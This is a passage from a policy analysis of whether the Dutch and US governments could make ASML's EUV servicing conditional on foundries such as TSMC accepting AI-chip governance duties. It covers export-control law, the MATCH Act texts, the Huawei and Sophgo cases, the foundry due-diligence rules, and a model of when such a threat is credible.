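The Dutch government could also ask TSMC for a voluntary commitment before renewing ASML's licence. That would avoid an early court case as long as everyone agreed. If TSMC later broke the commitment, the government would have to revoke ASML's licence, and ASML could challenge the revocation.

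### Whether the decision is Dutch or European

Export controls involve both trade policy, which belongs to the EU, and national security, which remains the responsibility of each member state. In the *Werner* and *Leifer* judgments of 1995, the EU's Court of Justice held that restrictions on dual-use exports are part of trade policy even when a country adopts them for security reasons. Member states can therefore impose their own controls only where EU law allows them.

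The EU writes the common export control list and the licensing criteria, and the Netherlands decides ASML's licence applications because the company is based there. The European Commission cannot grant or revoke ASML's licences. The EU could stop exports to a foundry through sanctions, but all 27 member states would have to agree, and they seem very unlikely to sanction TSMC for refusing to file production reports.

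Germany has less say over ASML's support than its role in the supply chain suggests, because Zeiss and Trumpf ship optics and lasers to ASML within the EU, which normally requires no export licence. If a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea lost ASML's support and tried to buy the same parts directly from the German companies, German authorities would decide whether to allow the export. The Dutch government would therefore need German cooperation to keep the foundry from getting parts this way.

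### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

The Export Administration Regulations, which the US Commerce Department enforces, apply to goods in the United States and to American goods anywhere in the world. The modules that ASML ships abroad from its light-source factory in San Diego are therefore American exports, even though ASML is Dutch. The US government could require a licence to send them to the Netherlands, or allow the export only if the finished scanner or replacement part does not go to a particular foundry. It could also interrupt the supply of any replacement droplet generators and collectors that come from San Diego, without claiming authority over the rest of the scanner.

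For foreign-made machines, American law has two further tests. The de minimis rule asks how much controlled American content a machine contains:

American share = value of controlled American content / value of the machine × 100

The usual threshold is 25 per cent controlled American content by value, or about €60 million for an ASML EUV system at the average price of about €240 million. The EUV machine that China failed to obtain was below the threshold, according to amuse on X, so Washington could not block the sale itself and had to persuade the Dutch to do so. The Commerce Department can lower the threshold. Its October 2023 rule set the threshold at zero for certain immersion scanners going to advanced Chinese factories, which brought the two older ASML models under American controls.

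The rule counts only "controlled" components, meaning those that would need an American licence for the country where the finished machine is going, and this limits it more than the percentage does. A part that needs a licence for China but not for Taiwan adds nothing to the American share of a scanner bound for Taiwan. To control ASML's supplies to TSMC, Washington would therefore first have to require a licence for Taiwan for some of the contents, even if it set the threshold at zero.

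The foreign direct product rule covers a foreign-made item if American technology or software produced it, or if it came from a plant whose main equipment is a product of American technology. The item also has to be going to a country, user or use that the rule names. A scanner with few American parts may still meet the production requirement because of the software or equipment ASML used to make it.

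In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended this rule to chipmaking equipment bound for China. It exempted equipment exported from the Netherlands, Japan and several other allied countries, which were expected to apply their own controls. Washington could remove the exemption. If ASML then broke the rule, the United States could fine it, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology, as ChinaTalk explains.

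American law also applies to some of the people who service ASML's machines. Since October 2022 it has restricted how American citizens and residents can help with advanced chip production in China, even when they work for foreign companies. A similar rule covering chip production elsewhere would affect ASML's American engineers, but not their Dutch or Taiwanese colleagues.

No current rule requires ASML to withhold EUV support from an allied foundry that refuses a chip governance duty. To create such a requirement, the Commerce Department would have to name the foundries or their countries, define the duty and attach it to licences. The department has broad authority to control exports for national security and foreign policy reasons. Congress has also exempted these controls from most of the usual procedures for challenging federal regulations, so ASML would have fewer grounds for a lawsuit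 than in the Netherlands.

The Commerce Department already attaches conditions to licences. Its validated end-user programme partly resembled a conditional licence for factories, because approved companies could receive equipment without separate licences if they agreed to keep records and allow visits by American officials.

The Commerce Department could apply the foreign direct product rule to AI chips themselves, since foundries also depend on American tools for deposition, etching and measurement. It could then prohibit a sale, or license it on conditions and penalise the foundry for a breach. Withholding ASML's support would give Washington a second threat. That threat matters much more to the Dutch government, which has no such rule for chips, but Dutch authority to attach the necessary conditions is more doubtful than Washington's.

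### The MATCH Act, from its text

The MATCH Act would extend American control over ASML's servicing further than any existing rule. Its sponsors want the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American restrictions on equipment for Chinese chipmakers, and the bill would have the United States impose them if the two countries do not.

Three published versions of the MATCH Act differ on important points. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) is the House bill as introduced, and the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) is the Senate version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) is a replacement text offered in the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

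| Provision | House bill as introduced | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to adopt controls | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Exports to covered factories | Policy of denying licences | Policy of denying licences | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered factories | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no policy of denial in the main servicing clause |

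The committee approved the substitute, with further amendments, by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April 2026, according to the legislation-tracking website BillTrack50.

The original House bill's definition of a covered facility starts with factories in China or another "country of concern" that make advanced chips. This part of the definition exempts existing factories owned and operated by companies based outside those countries, such as Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* says the bill would designate every factory run by CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC.

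Both House texts define servicing broadly enough to include nearly all of ASML's support. The definition covers installation, calibration, repair, testing, diagnosis, software updates, training, process adjustments and advice on maintenance, whether an engineer does the work on site or remotely. The texts do not require ASML to disable a machine remotely.

Under the original timetable, American agencies would have 60 days to list the equipment and factories that the Act covers. After 90 days, they would brief Congress on negotiations with allies. By day 150, they would have to either certify that the allies had adopted equivalent controls or name those that had not. The Senate bill sets stricter conditions for acting against an ally. Officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially harm American security.

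Under the bill, if an ally had not adopted the controls in time, the Commerce Department would impose them itself. It would claim jurisdiction over covered equipment exported from that country, require licences for servicing, and prohibit exports to covered factories. The items within the bill's reach include foreign goods with any American content and goods containing a chip presumed to have been designed or made with American technology, so almost any modern scanner would qualify.

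The House substitute also describes an indirect method, which is to restrict how companies use American components that Washington already controls. The components it lists for agencies to consider include deep-ultraviolet light sources, optics and lasers. The same method would work for the EUV light source.

Another method in the substitute relies on General Prohibition 10 of the American export rules, which forbids anyone from servicing a controlled item if they know it was involved in a violation. The prohibition could cover a scanner that a Chinese factory acquired or used illegally. It would be of little use against TSMC, whose scanners arrived lawfully, unless Washington first changed the rules on how TSMC could use them.

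### One clause about a factory's customers

One phrase in the original House bill could have covered a foundry in an allied country. Besides factories in countries of concern, the bill's definition of a covered facility includes any factory that "is or ever has been" under the control of certain Chinese companies, including Huawei, or "manufacturing at the direction of" them. This part of the definition applies even if the factory is outside China.

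TSMC made processors for Huawei until 2020, so the definition, read literally, could have covered a TSMC factory in Taiwan. The bill's fallback would then have required a licence to service that factory, with a policy of denial. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this. Their summary describes only factories run by the five Chinese companies, the Senate bill limits its servicing rule to countries of concern, and the House substitute dropped the phrase.

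Even on this reading, the bill would not have created a workable duty, because a factory that had ever made a covered chip could not regain support by stopping. But the phrase shows that legislators could use a short clause to link servicing to a foundry's choice of customers.

The MATCH Act's conditions for lifting controls apply to allied governments, not to factories. If the Netherlands adopted equivalent rules, Washington could withdraw its own controls on exports from the Netherlands. If Washington then found that the Dutch had weakened those rules, it would have to restore its controls within 60 days. TSMC, Samsung and Intel would not have to report chips or screen customers to keep their scanners running.

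### Where the bill stood on 4 December 2026

Supporters in Congress tried to pass the bill by attaching it to the annual defence bill, which sets military policy and nearly always becomes law. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, reported that three House committee chairmen called for this on 12 November. By then, a Senate version had also been written as an amendment to the defence bill, with the 150-day deadline and possible 90-day extension.

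On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites unnamed people who said Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the MATCH Act and two bills about AI chips. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a more cautious Politico report that Scott had signalled his support for the first time. The MATCH Act was therefore likely to become law, but both chambers still had to vote on the package and the president had to sign it.

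Eastland also reports that a late change to the Act would let ASML service restricted tools in China with American permission, instead of banning the work outright. Eastland does not say how officials would decide applications, and the House substitute had already left this unclear. Its main clause requires a licence for servicing without calling for refusal, but a later clause on annual reports applies "the same standard" as for exports, which could mean a presumption of denial.

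The change could matter beyond China. Unlike a ban, a licence could allow servicing under certain conditions, such as a promise to use the scanner only for older kinds of chip. If Washington granted such licences and managed to check compliance, it would gain experience with conditional support.

The deadline was also unclear. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* says allies have eight months to comply, which could refer to the House substitute's 240 days or to the other versions' 150 days plus the full extension.

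The Chip Security Act, one of the accompanying bills, would direct the Commerce Department to require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a way to track their location or monitor the inventory. The bill is an example of how Congress prefers to impose such duties, through rules on the chips themselves and with no role for ASML.

### The Dutch response and the EU Blocking Statute

The Dutch government objected mainly to who would make the decision. IO+ reports that in November 2026 it called the bill's extraterritorial provisions "unacceptable" and insisted that export controls are a national matter. It prefers to decide licences case by case. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands was focused on preventing the bill from passing. The government was also concerned about ASML's sales in China and the risk of Chinese retaliation.

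The Netherlands then sought European support. At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed its position, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state media report based on Politico. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, called the bill a European problem, although his government was defending its right to make its own licensing decisions.

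Sjoerdsma also said that the American administration could choose not to implement the Act, according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. The published texts leave less room for this than his remark implies, because they require the Commerce Department to act if an ally's controls fall short. But they also let officials accept different rules that have "the same practical effect", a phrase that an administration wanting a compromise could interpret generously. To limit such compromises, the House substitute forbids officials from using its extension to accept weaker allied controls.

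*Готовим меры против США* (2026), an article in the Russian trade publication CNews, reports that a trade-policy expert consulted by Reuters said the EU could turn to its Blocking Statute if the Act became law and Washington applied it. The EU adopted the statute in 1996 in response to American laws on Cuba, Libya and Iran, and last activated it in 2018 over sanctions on Iran.

The EU's blocking statute forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex. It also prevents European courts from enforcing judgments based on those laws, and lets companies claim compensation for damage the laws cause. For the statute to cover the MATCH Act, the European Commission would have to add the act to the annex, subject to objections from the European Parliament and the member states. ASML would then need the Commission's permission to comply with American restrictions, which it could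 get by showing that refusing to comply would seriously damage its interests or those of the EU.

ASML would have strong grounds to ask for an exemption from the EU blocking statute, because obeying it would risk American penalties and the loss of American technology, including the light source that every EUV scanner needs. ASML's San Diego subsidiary is an American company, so the statute could not make it export parts against an American order. The statute also failed to keep large European companies such as Total in Iran after 2018, because access to the American market mattered more to them, and ASML depends on the United States for essential parts as well as sales.

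The Blocking Statute could also apply if Washington ordered ASML to make its support for TSMC conditional on a chip governance duty. The EU could list that order even if it sympathised with the duty, because it would object to Washington setting the terms for a Dutch company's exports. The Dutch and US governments would avoid the conflict if they agreed that the Netherlands would decide ASML's licences and the United States would apply matching terms to the parts from San Diego.

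## How tool controls have already changed what foundries do

The United States has made foundries drop customers, check new ones and report on some of their orders. Each time, it claimed legal authority over them because their factories use American tools. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, but Huawei later obtained a large number of TSMC-made AI dies through another company's orders. Since 2025, foundries have had to presume that any advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they have specific grounds not to.

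### The rules that ended TSMC's work for Huawei

In May 2019 the US government put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, on its Entity List, which meant suppliers needed a US licence to send it anything covered by American export rules. TSMC kept shipping the processors it made for Huawei in Taiwan, because most contained too little American content by value for the rules to apply. According to EMSNow's *BIS Amends Direct Product Rule To Target Huawei* (2020), the Commerce Department objected that Huawei was still commissioning chips from overseas foundries that used American software and technology.

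On 15 May 2020 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap with *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), which amended the foreign direct product rule. The amendment covered chips that were direct products of certain American technology and chipmaking equipment, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. Government Tightens Export Control of Direct Products of U.S. Technologies* (2020). A foundry using such equipment now needed a licence to send Huawei a processor that Huawei had designed. TSMC could be punished for an unlicensed shipment, but the rule did not stop anyone from supplying TSMC with tools, parts or engineers.

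TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after 15 May. Foundries could still ship chips already in production until 14 September, and on 16 July TSMC told investors that it planned no shipments to Huawei after the September deadline. Huawei had provided about 14 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2019.

Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed. In August the department issued a second rule that added more of Huawei's foreign affiliates to the Entity List, ended a temporary licence and amended the direct product rule again to cover other companies' designs as well (Justia, *Bureau of Industry and Security 2020*, 2020).

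Losing such a large customer cost TSMC less than might be expected. Other buyers took over the capacity, and its revenue rose by about a quarter in 2020. The case is good evidence that a foundry will drop one named customer when the US government demands it, but weaker evidence that it would comply with duties that reduce its total output, such as a volume cap.

Washington later used the same method against designers of AI chips. In October 2023 it listed the Chinese companies Biren and Moore Threads and their subsidiaries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* reports that foundries then needed a licence to send chips to these companies or to anyone acting on their behalf.

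These controls depended on what the foundry knew. The May 2020 control applied only when there was "knowledge" that an item was destined for a listed company, according to the official summary in Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security May 19, 2020* (2020). American export rules define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. But a foundry that asked its customer ordinary questions and got false answers could still plausibly claim not to have known.

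### Huawei's dies under Sophgo's name

In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a die made by TSMC. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei. According to a Dutch article in Tweakers based on Reuters' reporting, TSMC immediately stopped supplying Sophgo, which Washington later blacklisted.

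Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC had made nearly three million dies of this design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. If his outside estimate is roughly right, Sophgo's orders were a major source of AI processors for Huawei after TSMC had formally stopped supplying it.

A foundry knows who pays for an order, what the layout looks like, how many wafers the customer wants and where to send them. It does not normally learn who will buy the finished processor, and a dishonest customer can lie about it. TSMC had no orders from Huawei and shipped nothing to it directly, so checking its customer list would have found no problem.

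TSMC did have some warning signs, however. It had made the original Ascend 910 for Huawei before the 2020 rules, so it may have had an earlier design from the same family in its records. It also knew that it was making large AI dies in quantity for a company with little presence in that market. Comparing one customer's layout with another's would have raised confidentiality problems, and no American rule required it. But an analyst quoted by Tweakers said the risk of the technology reaching a company like Huawei was too high.

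The Commerce Department investigated whether TSMC had broken American export rules. Reuters' sources said in April 2025 that the fine could be $1 billion or more. TSMC said it was cooperating and had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. No charge or settlement appears to have become public since then, so it remains unclear how much American law required a foundry to find out for itself.

In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252.5 million for 56 export-control violations involving equipment it had sent to the Chinese foundry SMIC through South Korea, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. The equipment was worth about $126 million. American law allows fines of up to twice a transaction's value, so a $1 billion fine would imply at least $500 million worth of chips.

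The department also banned Applied Materials from exporting for three years, but suspended the ban on condition that the company pays and completes two audits. Such a ban on TSMC would worry it far more than a fine, because American companies could no longer send it tools, parts and software. American chip controls would then cause the same loss of support that a cut-off by ASML would threaten.

### Presuming that an advanced chip is an AI chip

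The US government reacted to the Sophgo case within weeks. In November 2024 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had ordered TSMC by letter to stop shipping AI chips made at 7 nanometres or below to Chinese customers. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains that the rule took effect on 16 January, but companies had until 31 January to meet some of its obligations.

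The rule applies to foundries and to companies that package and test chips. They must presume that a logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below is a controlled AI chip meant for data centres, and they need a licence wherever such a chip would require one. Foundries can make 16-nanometre chips without ASML's EUV machines, so the presumption covers many products that do not depend on them.

American rules define a controlled AI chip mainly by its total processing performance:

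Total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × number of bits per operation

The main limit is 4,800, with a lower one for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor from 2022, scores almost 16,000. A foundry cannot easily check this figure because it depends partly on the clock speed and on how many of the chip's processing units the designer switches on. It does know the manufacturing process and the size of the die, so the rule includes a test based on those:

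Approximate transistor count = transistors per square millimetre × die area, added up over all dies in the package

Chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors can pass. That includes phone processors such as Apple's A17 Pro, which has 19 billion, but not the H100, which has 80 billion. Published estimates of transistor density show that the limit's effect varies with the manufacturing process.

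| Process | Transistors per square millimetre, estimated | Die area at which the count reaches 30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nanometres | 30 million | 1,000 square millimetres |
| 7 nanometres | 90 million | 333 square millimetres |
| 5 nanometres | 140 million | 214 square millimetres |

A scanner's exposure field measures at most 858 square millimetres, so a single 16-nanometre die always passes the test, although several in one package might not. Huawei gave the area of the original Ascend 910's main die as 456 square millimetres, which works out at about 41 billion transistors at 7 nanometres. If Sophgo's die was a similar size, it would have failed, and TSMC would have needed a licence to ship it even if it believed everything Sophgo said about the buyer.

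This is a much better basis for a duty than the foundry's knowledge of the final user, because the foundry can measure the chip. But the test has to cover packaging, since a designer could otherwise order several small dies and have another company join them into a large processor. A foundry can use the transistor count only if the foundry itself packages the chip outside China and other embargoed places, or if a packager approved by the US government confirms the count. From 2027, approved packagers may also apply slightly higher limits to chips without high-bandwidth memory.

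A foundry can also overcome the presumption if the designer attests that the chip is below the performance limit. The designer must be either "approved", meaning it has applied to the US government and passed a review, or "authorised". Wilson Sonsini, an American law firm, says an authorised designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries and no Chinese parent. The designer must also give the foundry an end-user vetting form and other information, which the foundry passes on to the US government.

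The 2025 rule therefore already requires foundries to do some of the customer screening and output reporting that a government might want. The reports cover only particular designers' orders, so they would not give a regulator the total number of AI chips a foundry has made. The attestations also rely on the designer's honesty.

### From the 2025 rule to the halted orders of November 2026

The rule was still in force in December 2026, and officials had amended it twice that year. In April the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December. After that date, a designer that has applied can count as authorised for only 180 days. According to the notice, officials also needed more time to process applications, and the bureau expects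 the extension to produce 20 more approved designers. Designers in allied countries have therefore been able to use the easier status for almost two years without a government review.

The second amendment was much stricter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It gives foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips.

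| Ground for treating a chip as uncontrolled | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then, for designers based in or owned from the restricted countries |
|---|---|---|
| An approved designer attests to its performance | Available | Available |
| An authorised designer attests to its performance | Available to designers from Taiwan and certain allies | Available only if the designer qualifies |
| The foundry packages it and the transistor count is low enough | Available | Not available |
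| An approved packager confirms the transistor count | Available | Not available |

The restricted countries include some partners of the United States as well as China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless Washington has already approved them.

The change was aimed partly at shell companies. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean trade newspaper, reports that Chinese companies could use shell companies in third countries to obtain advanced chips, and that foundries had relied on approved packagers to process third-country designers' orders quickly. It also reports concern about lost business at Samsung's foundry and South Korean packagers.

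TSMC started applying the rule in early 2025. In February of that year, the trade press reported that it was withholding chips at 16 nanometres and below from Chinese designers unless an approved packager handled them. It reacted to the November 2026 amendment within a day. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported on 20 November, citing unnamed sources, that TSMC would halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtained American licences. Chinese designers would mostly have to use 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Publicly, TSMC said only that it knew of the rules and would comply where they applied.

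The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had paused shipments to both Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it checked them. An unnamed source told Nikkei that the rule covered chips for phones and self-driving cars as well as AI chips, and would hurt start-ups across Asia. TSMC had not confirmed the pause. The 16-nanometre presumption dates from January 2025, although Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* presents it as new. The new rule removed the transistor-count test, which had let many of these smaller chips through.

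A foundry that cannot quickly tell whether an order is lawful has good reason to stop it, because an unlicensed shipment could harm the foundry far more than a delayed one. This makes a broad duty easy to enforce in the short run. But much of the burden falls on customers who have done nothing wrong, and they can lobby for exceptions.

The same rule shows how little a foundry can contribute further along the supply chain. Foundries must check whether Chinese companies own or control their customers, directly or indirectly. A new control also requires a licence for chips that the supplier knows will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or a few other countries. The threshold is a combined processing performance of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), or about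 760 H100s. A foundry can investigate who owns the company that ordered a chip, but it will rarely know which data centre the chip ends up in, let alone who rents that data centre's computing power.

Washington has also set a volume cap, but it applies to the exporter rather than the foundry. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register lets companies apply to export certain AI chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100. A company's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to American users. The exporter must also show that production for China will not divert foundry capacity from chips for the United States. American officials therefore receive this assurance from the foundry's customer, although the foundry knows its own capacity best.

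### Permits for allied factories in China

The United States has attached conditions to the supply of chipmaking tools to factories that Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own in China. It exempted these factories when it restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and later brought them into its validated end-user programme. Companies in the programme must keep records, admit American officials, and use the equipment only for civilian purposes at the named sites.

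The exemption did not cover EUV machines. For other tools, the conditions applied to how the factories used the equipment, and did not require them to screen their chip buyers or report how many chips they made.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* on 2 September 2025. The rule withdrew validated end-user status from Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiaries, including Intel's former factory in Dalian, which SK Hynix had bought. It took effect on 31 December, the same day TSMC's factory in Nanjing lost its validated end-user status.

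The department said it intended to grant licences for the existing factories to keep operating, but not to expand capacity or upgrade their technology. It then issued annual licences, according to a Tom's Hardware article that SoylentNews reposted. TSMC told Reuters that its licence let suppliers send items under US export controls to Nanjing without their own licences, and that this "ensures uninterrupted fab operations and product deliveries".

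An annual licence gives Washington more leverage than an open-ended exemption. The factories constantly need spare parts, and their owners must reapply for permission every year. Washington can therefore add or tighten conditions without first accusing a company of a breach.

However, the way the exemption ended could make similar arrangements harder to negotiate. The department said it was closing a loophole, not penalizing companies for breaking the conditions. Companies that had apparently complied still lost their status. A foundry that had to accept a chip governance duty in return for continued ASML support would have reason to ask whether compliance guaranteed that support, and for how long.

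### Why the foundries complied

TSMC complied with the chip rules under several pressures at once, without losing any tools or parts. It would have had to replace its tools from Applied Materials, Lam, KLA and others to escape American jurisdiction. Washington could also fine it, block its supplies or stop American companies from dealing with it. North American customers provided about three-fifths of its revenue in 2019. Taiwan's government, which depends on American military support, did not try to stop it from complying.

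The same government applied all these pressures at once, so no one can tell from these cases how much each contributed. TSMC may have accepted losing Huawei's business mainly because losing Apple's or Nvidia's would have been much worse. A Dutch threat to withhold ASML's support would come without most of these pressures, because the Netherlands has no legal claim on TSMC's chips and cannot block access to TSMC's largest market.

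No government used ASML's support for EUV machines to impose a duty in any of these cases. The closest comparison is the refusal of new machines to SK Hynix. The company had planned to install EUV scanners at its memory factory in Wuxi, but Reuters reported in November 2021 that American opposition had put the plan in doubt. In January 2024, South Korean newspapers reported that SK Hynix planned to make more advanced memory in Wuxi anyway, by flying partly finished wafers to South Korea for the EUV steps and then back to China. Denying it the machines changed where it did some of its work, but did not oblige it to do anything about who bought the finished memory.

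## When a threat to withhold support is believable

A foundry threatened with losing ASML's support has to judge whether the government would carry out the threat. Stopping TSMC's EUV scanners would ruin the company, but it would also hurt the government responsible. TSMC might therefore refuse to comply and wait, with the outcome depending on what each side expects to lose.

### The foundry's choice and the government's

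A foundry is better off complying if:

p × L > C

Here p is the foundry's estimate of the probability that the government will withhold support if the foundry refuses the duty. L is what the foundry would then lose, and C is what the duty would cost it. C includes lost orders, paperwork and the risk that accepting one duty invites a demand for another. Complying is therefore worthwhile only if p is at least C / L.

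The government is better off carrying out the threat if:

G > D + R

G is the government's gain from withholding support, D is the damage to its own economy, including ASML's lost income, and R is the harm from retaliation by other governments. G is smaller than the value of the duty because the foundry has already refused. The government gains only a chance that the foundry will give in later, a warning to other foundries and, if the government wants fewer chips made, lower output.

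The foundry can estimate G, D and R itself. If it concludes that the government would lose by acting, it will put p close to zero, and even a very large L will not persuade it.

The first inequality also assumes that a foundry that complies will keep its support. If q is the probability that it will lose support anyway, the condition becomes (p − q) × L > C. Foundries have reason to worry about q, since Washington withdrew the special status of Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese factories without accusing either company of a breach.

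### A quarterly report and a lost customer

TSMC's results for the third quarter of 2026 give a rough idea of L. Its revenue was $46.72 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026) reports that 3-nanometre chips brought in 33 per cent of wafer revenue, 5-nanometre chips 28 per cent and 2-nanometre chips 8 per cent. TSMC uses EUV for all three, which together account for 69 per cent of wafer revenue. The example excludes 7-nanometre chips, which brought in another 10 per cent, because only some versions are made with EUV.

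If the same share applies to total revenue, about $32 billion of TSMC's quarterly sales depend on EUV. Its operating profit for the quarter was $27.4 billion. Without those sales, and with unchanged costs, it would have made an operating loss of about $5 billion.

The example compares a cheap duty with a costly one. The cheap one is a quarterly report on AI chip output, assumed to cost TSMC $5 million a quarter in staff, software and legal advice. The costly one is refusing a customer as important as Huawei was in 2019, when it provided 14 per cent of TSMC's revenue. At the 2026 level of sales, that share would be about $6.5 billion a quarter. Other buyers took over Huawei's capacity in 2020, so the table also shows a case in which TSMC resells 90 per cent of the capacity and loses $650 million a quarter.

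The mildest penalty is a late delivery of six scanners to a foundry that already has 200. These numbers are also assumptions. If output grows in line with the number of scanners, the delay costs the foundry 3 per cent of its EUV-based sales, or about $1 billion a quarter. Each cell in the table gives the lowest probability of the penalty at which the foundry would lose less money by complying than by refusing.

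| Duty, with its cost per quarter | All EUV output stops ($32 billion) | Half of EUV output stops ($16 billion) | Six scanners arrive late ($1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly report ($5 million) | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Refusing a customer, 90% of capacity resold ($650 million) | 2% | 4% | 65% |
| Refusing a customer, no capacity resold ($6.5 billion) | 20% | 41% | Complying never pays |

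These figures assume the penalty lasts as long as the duty. If TSMC expected the government to give up after three months but would lose the customer for a year, the 20 per cent in the bottom row would rise to about 80 per cent.

ASML's results give an estimate of part of D, the government's own loss. Of ASML's €11.7 billion in sales in the same quarter, €3.3 billion came from machines already installed. If TSMC accounts for 25% of both figures, again an assumption, ASML would lose about €800 million in sales per quarter by withholding support. If it also stopped delivering machines and could not sell them elsewhere, it would lose about €2.9 billion per quarter.

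The Dutch government might accept a loss of €800 million a quarter to stop a foundry from making processors for a hostile army, but it would hardly do so because TSMC had failed to file a report. TSMC would file the report if it saw even a slight risk of punishment, but it would need to be much surer that the government would act before it gave up the army's business.

### Why a shutdown is the hardest threat to believe

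ASML's losses are a small part of the total cost of a shutdown. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips and other processors for servers and computers, brought in 68 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter and smartphones 21 per cent, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026) gives cars' share as 4 per cent. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) lists Nvidia, Apple, AMD and Broadcom among TSMC's customers.

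If the United States ordered the shutdown, it would therefore cut off some of its own largest companies. The Netherlands would cut off the same companies if it acted alone, and could expect Washington to respond. As with any loss of EUV capacity, AI chips might be the last product to run short.

The damage to ASML would also outlast the dispute. Its largest customer would have less money for new machines, and every other foundry would have learned that support can stop for political reasons. They would probably all stockpile parts and take more interest in any alternative supplier.

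A larger penalty therefore raises the loss, L, but usually lowers its perceived probability, p. If TSMC sees a 1 per cent chance of a complete shutdown, its expected loss is $320 million a quarter. If it sees a 50 per cent chance that six scanners will arrive late, its expected loss is $500 million. The threat of late delivery would put more pressure on TSMC, although a shutdown would do 32 times as much damage.

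The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out the theory behind such threats in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that international networks, such as those for payments and data, tend to develop around a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub, and the institutions to use it, can collect information from the hub (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access to it (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main cases is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks. In 2012 the EU, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

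The Netherlands has authority over ASML and a licensing office that can stop the company's exports, so it can create what Farrell and Newman call a chokepoint effect. Banks elsewhere could keep using SWIFT after Iranian banks were disconnected, but TSMC is itself a hub, and cutting it off would interrupt supply to most buyers of advanced chips. Farrell and Newman's theory explains well why the Netherlands could hurt TSMC, but it is less useful for judging whether the Dutch government would accept the consequences.

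A threat that would also hurt the side making it is more believable if that side can't choose whether to carry it out. The MATCH Act tries to remove this choice in dealing with allied governments by ordering the Commerce Department to act if they miss a deadline. A licensing authority could do something similar by issuing short-term licences for ASML's parts, with each licence expiring unless the foundry has filed its report. Support would then lapse unless officials acted to continue it. This would raise p, but ministers could still extend the licence at the last minute, and TSMC would expect them to if the alternative was a shortage of phones.

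### Delays, queues and rewards

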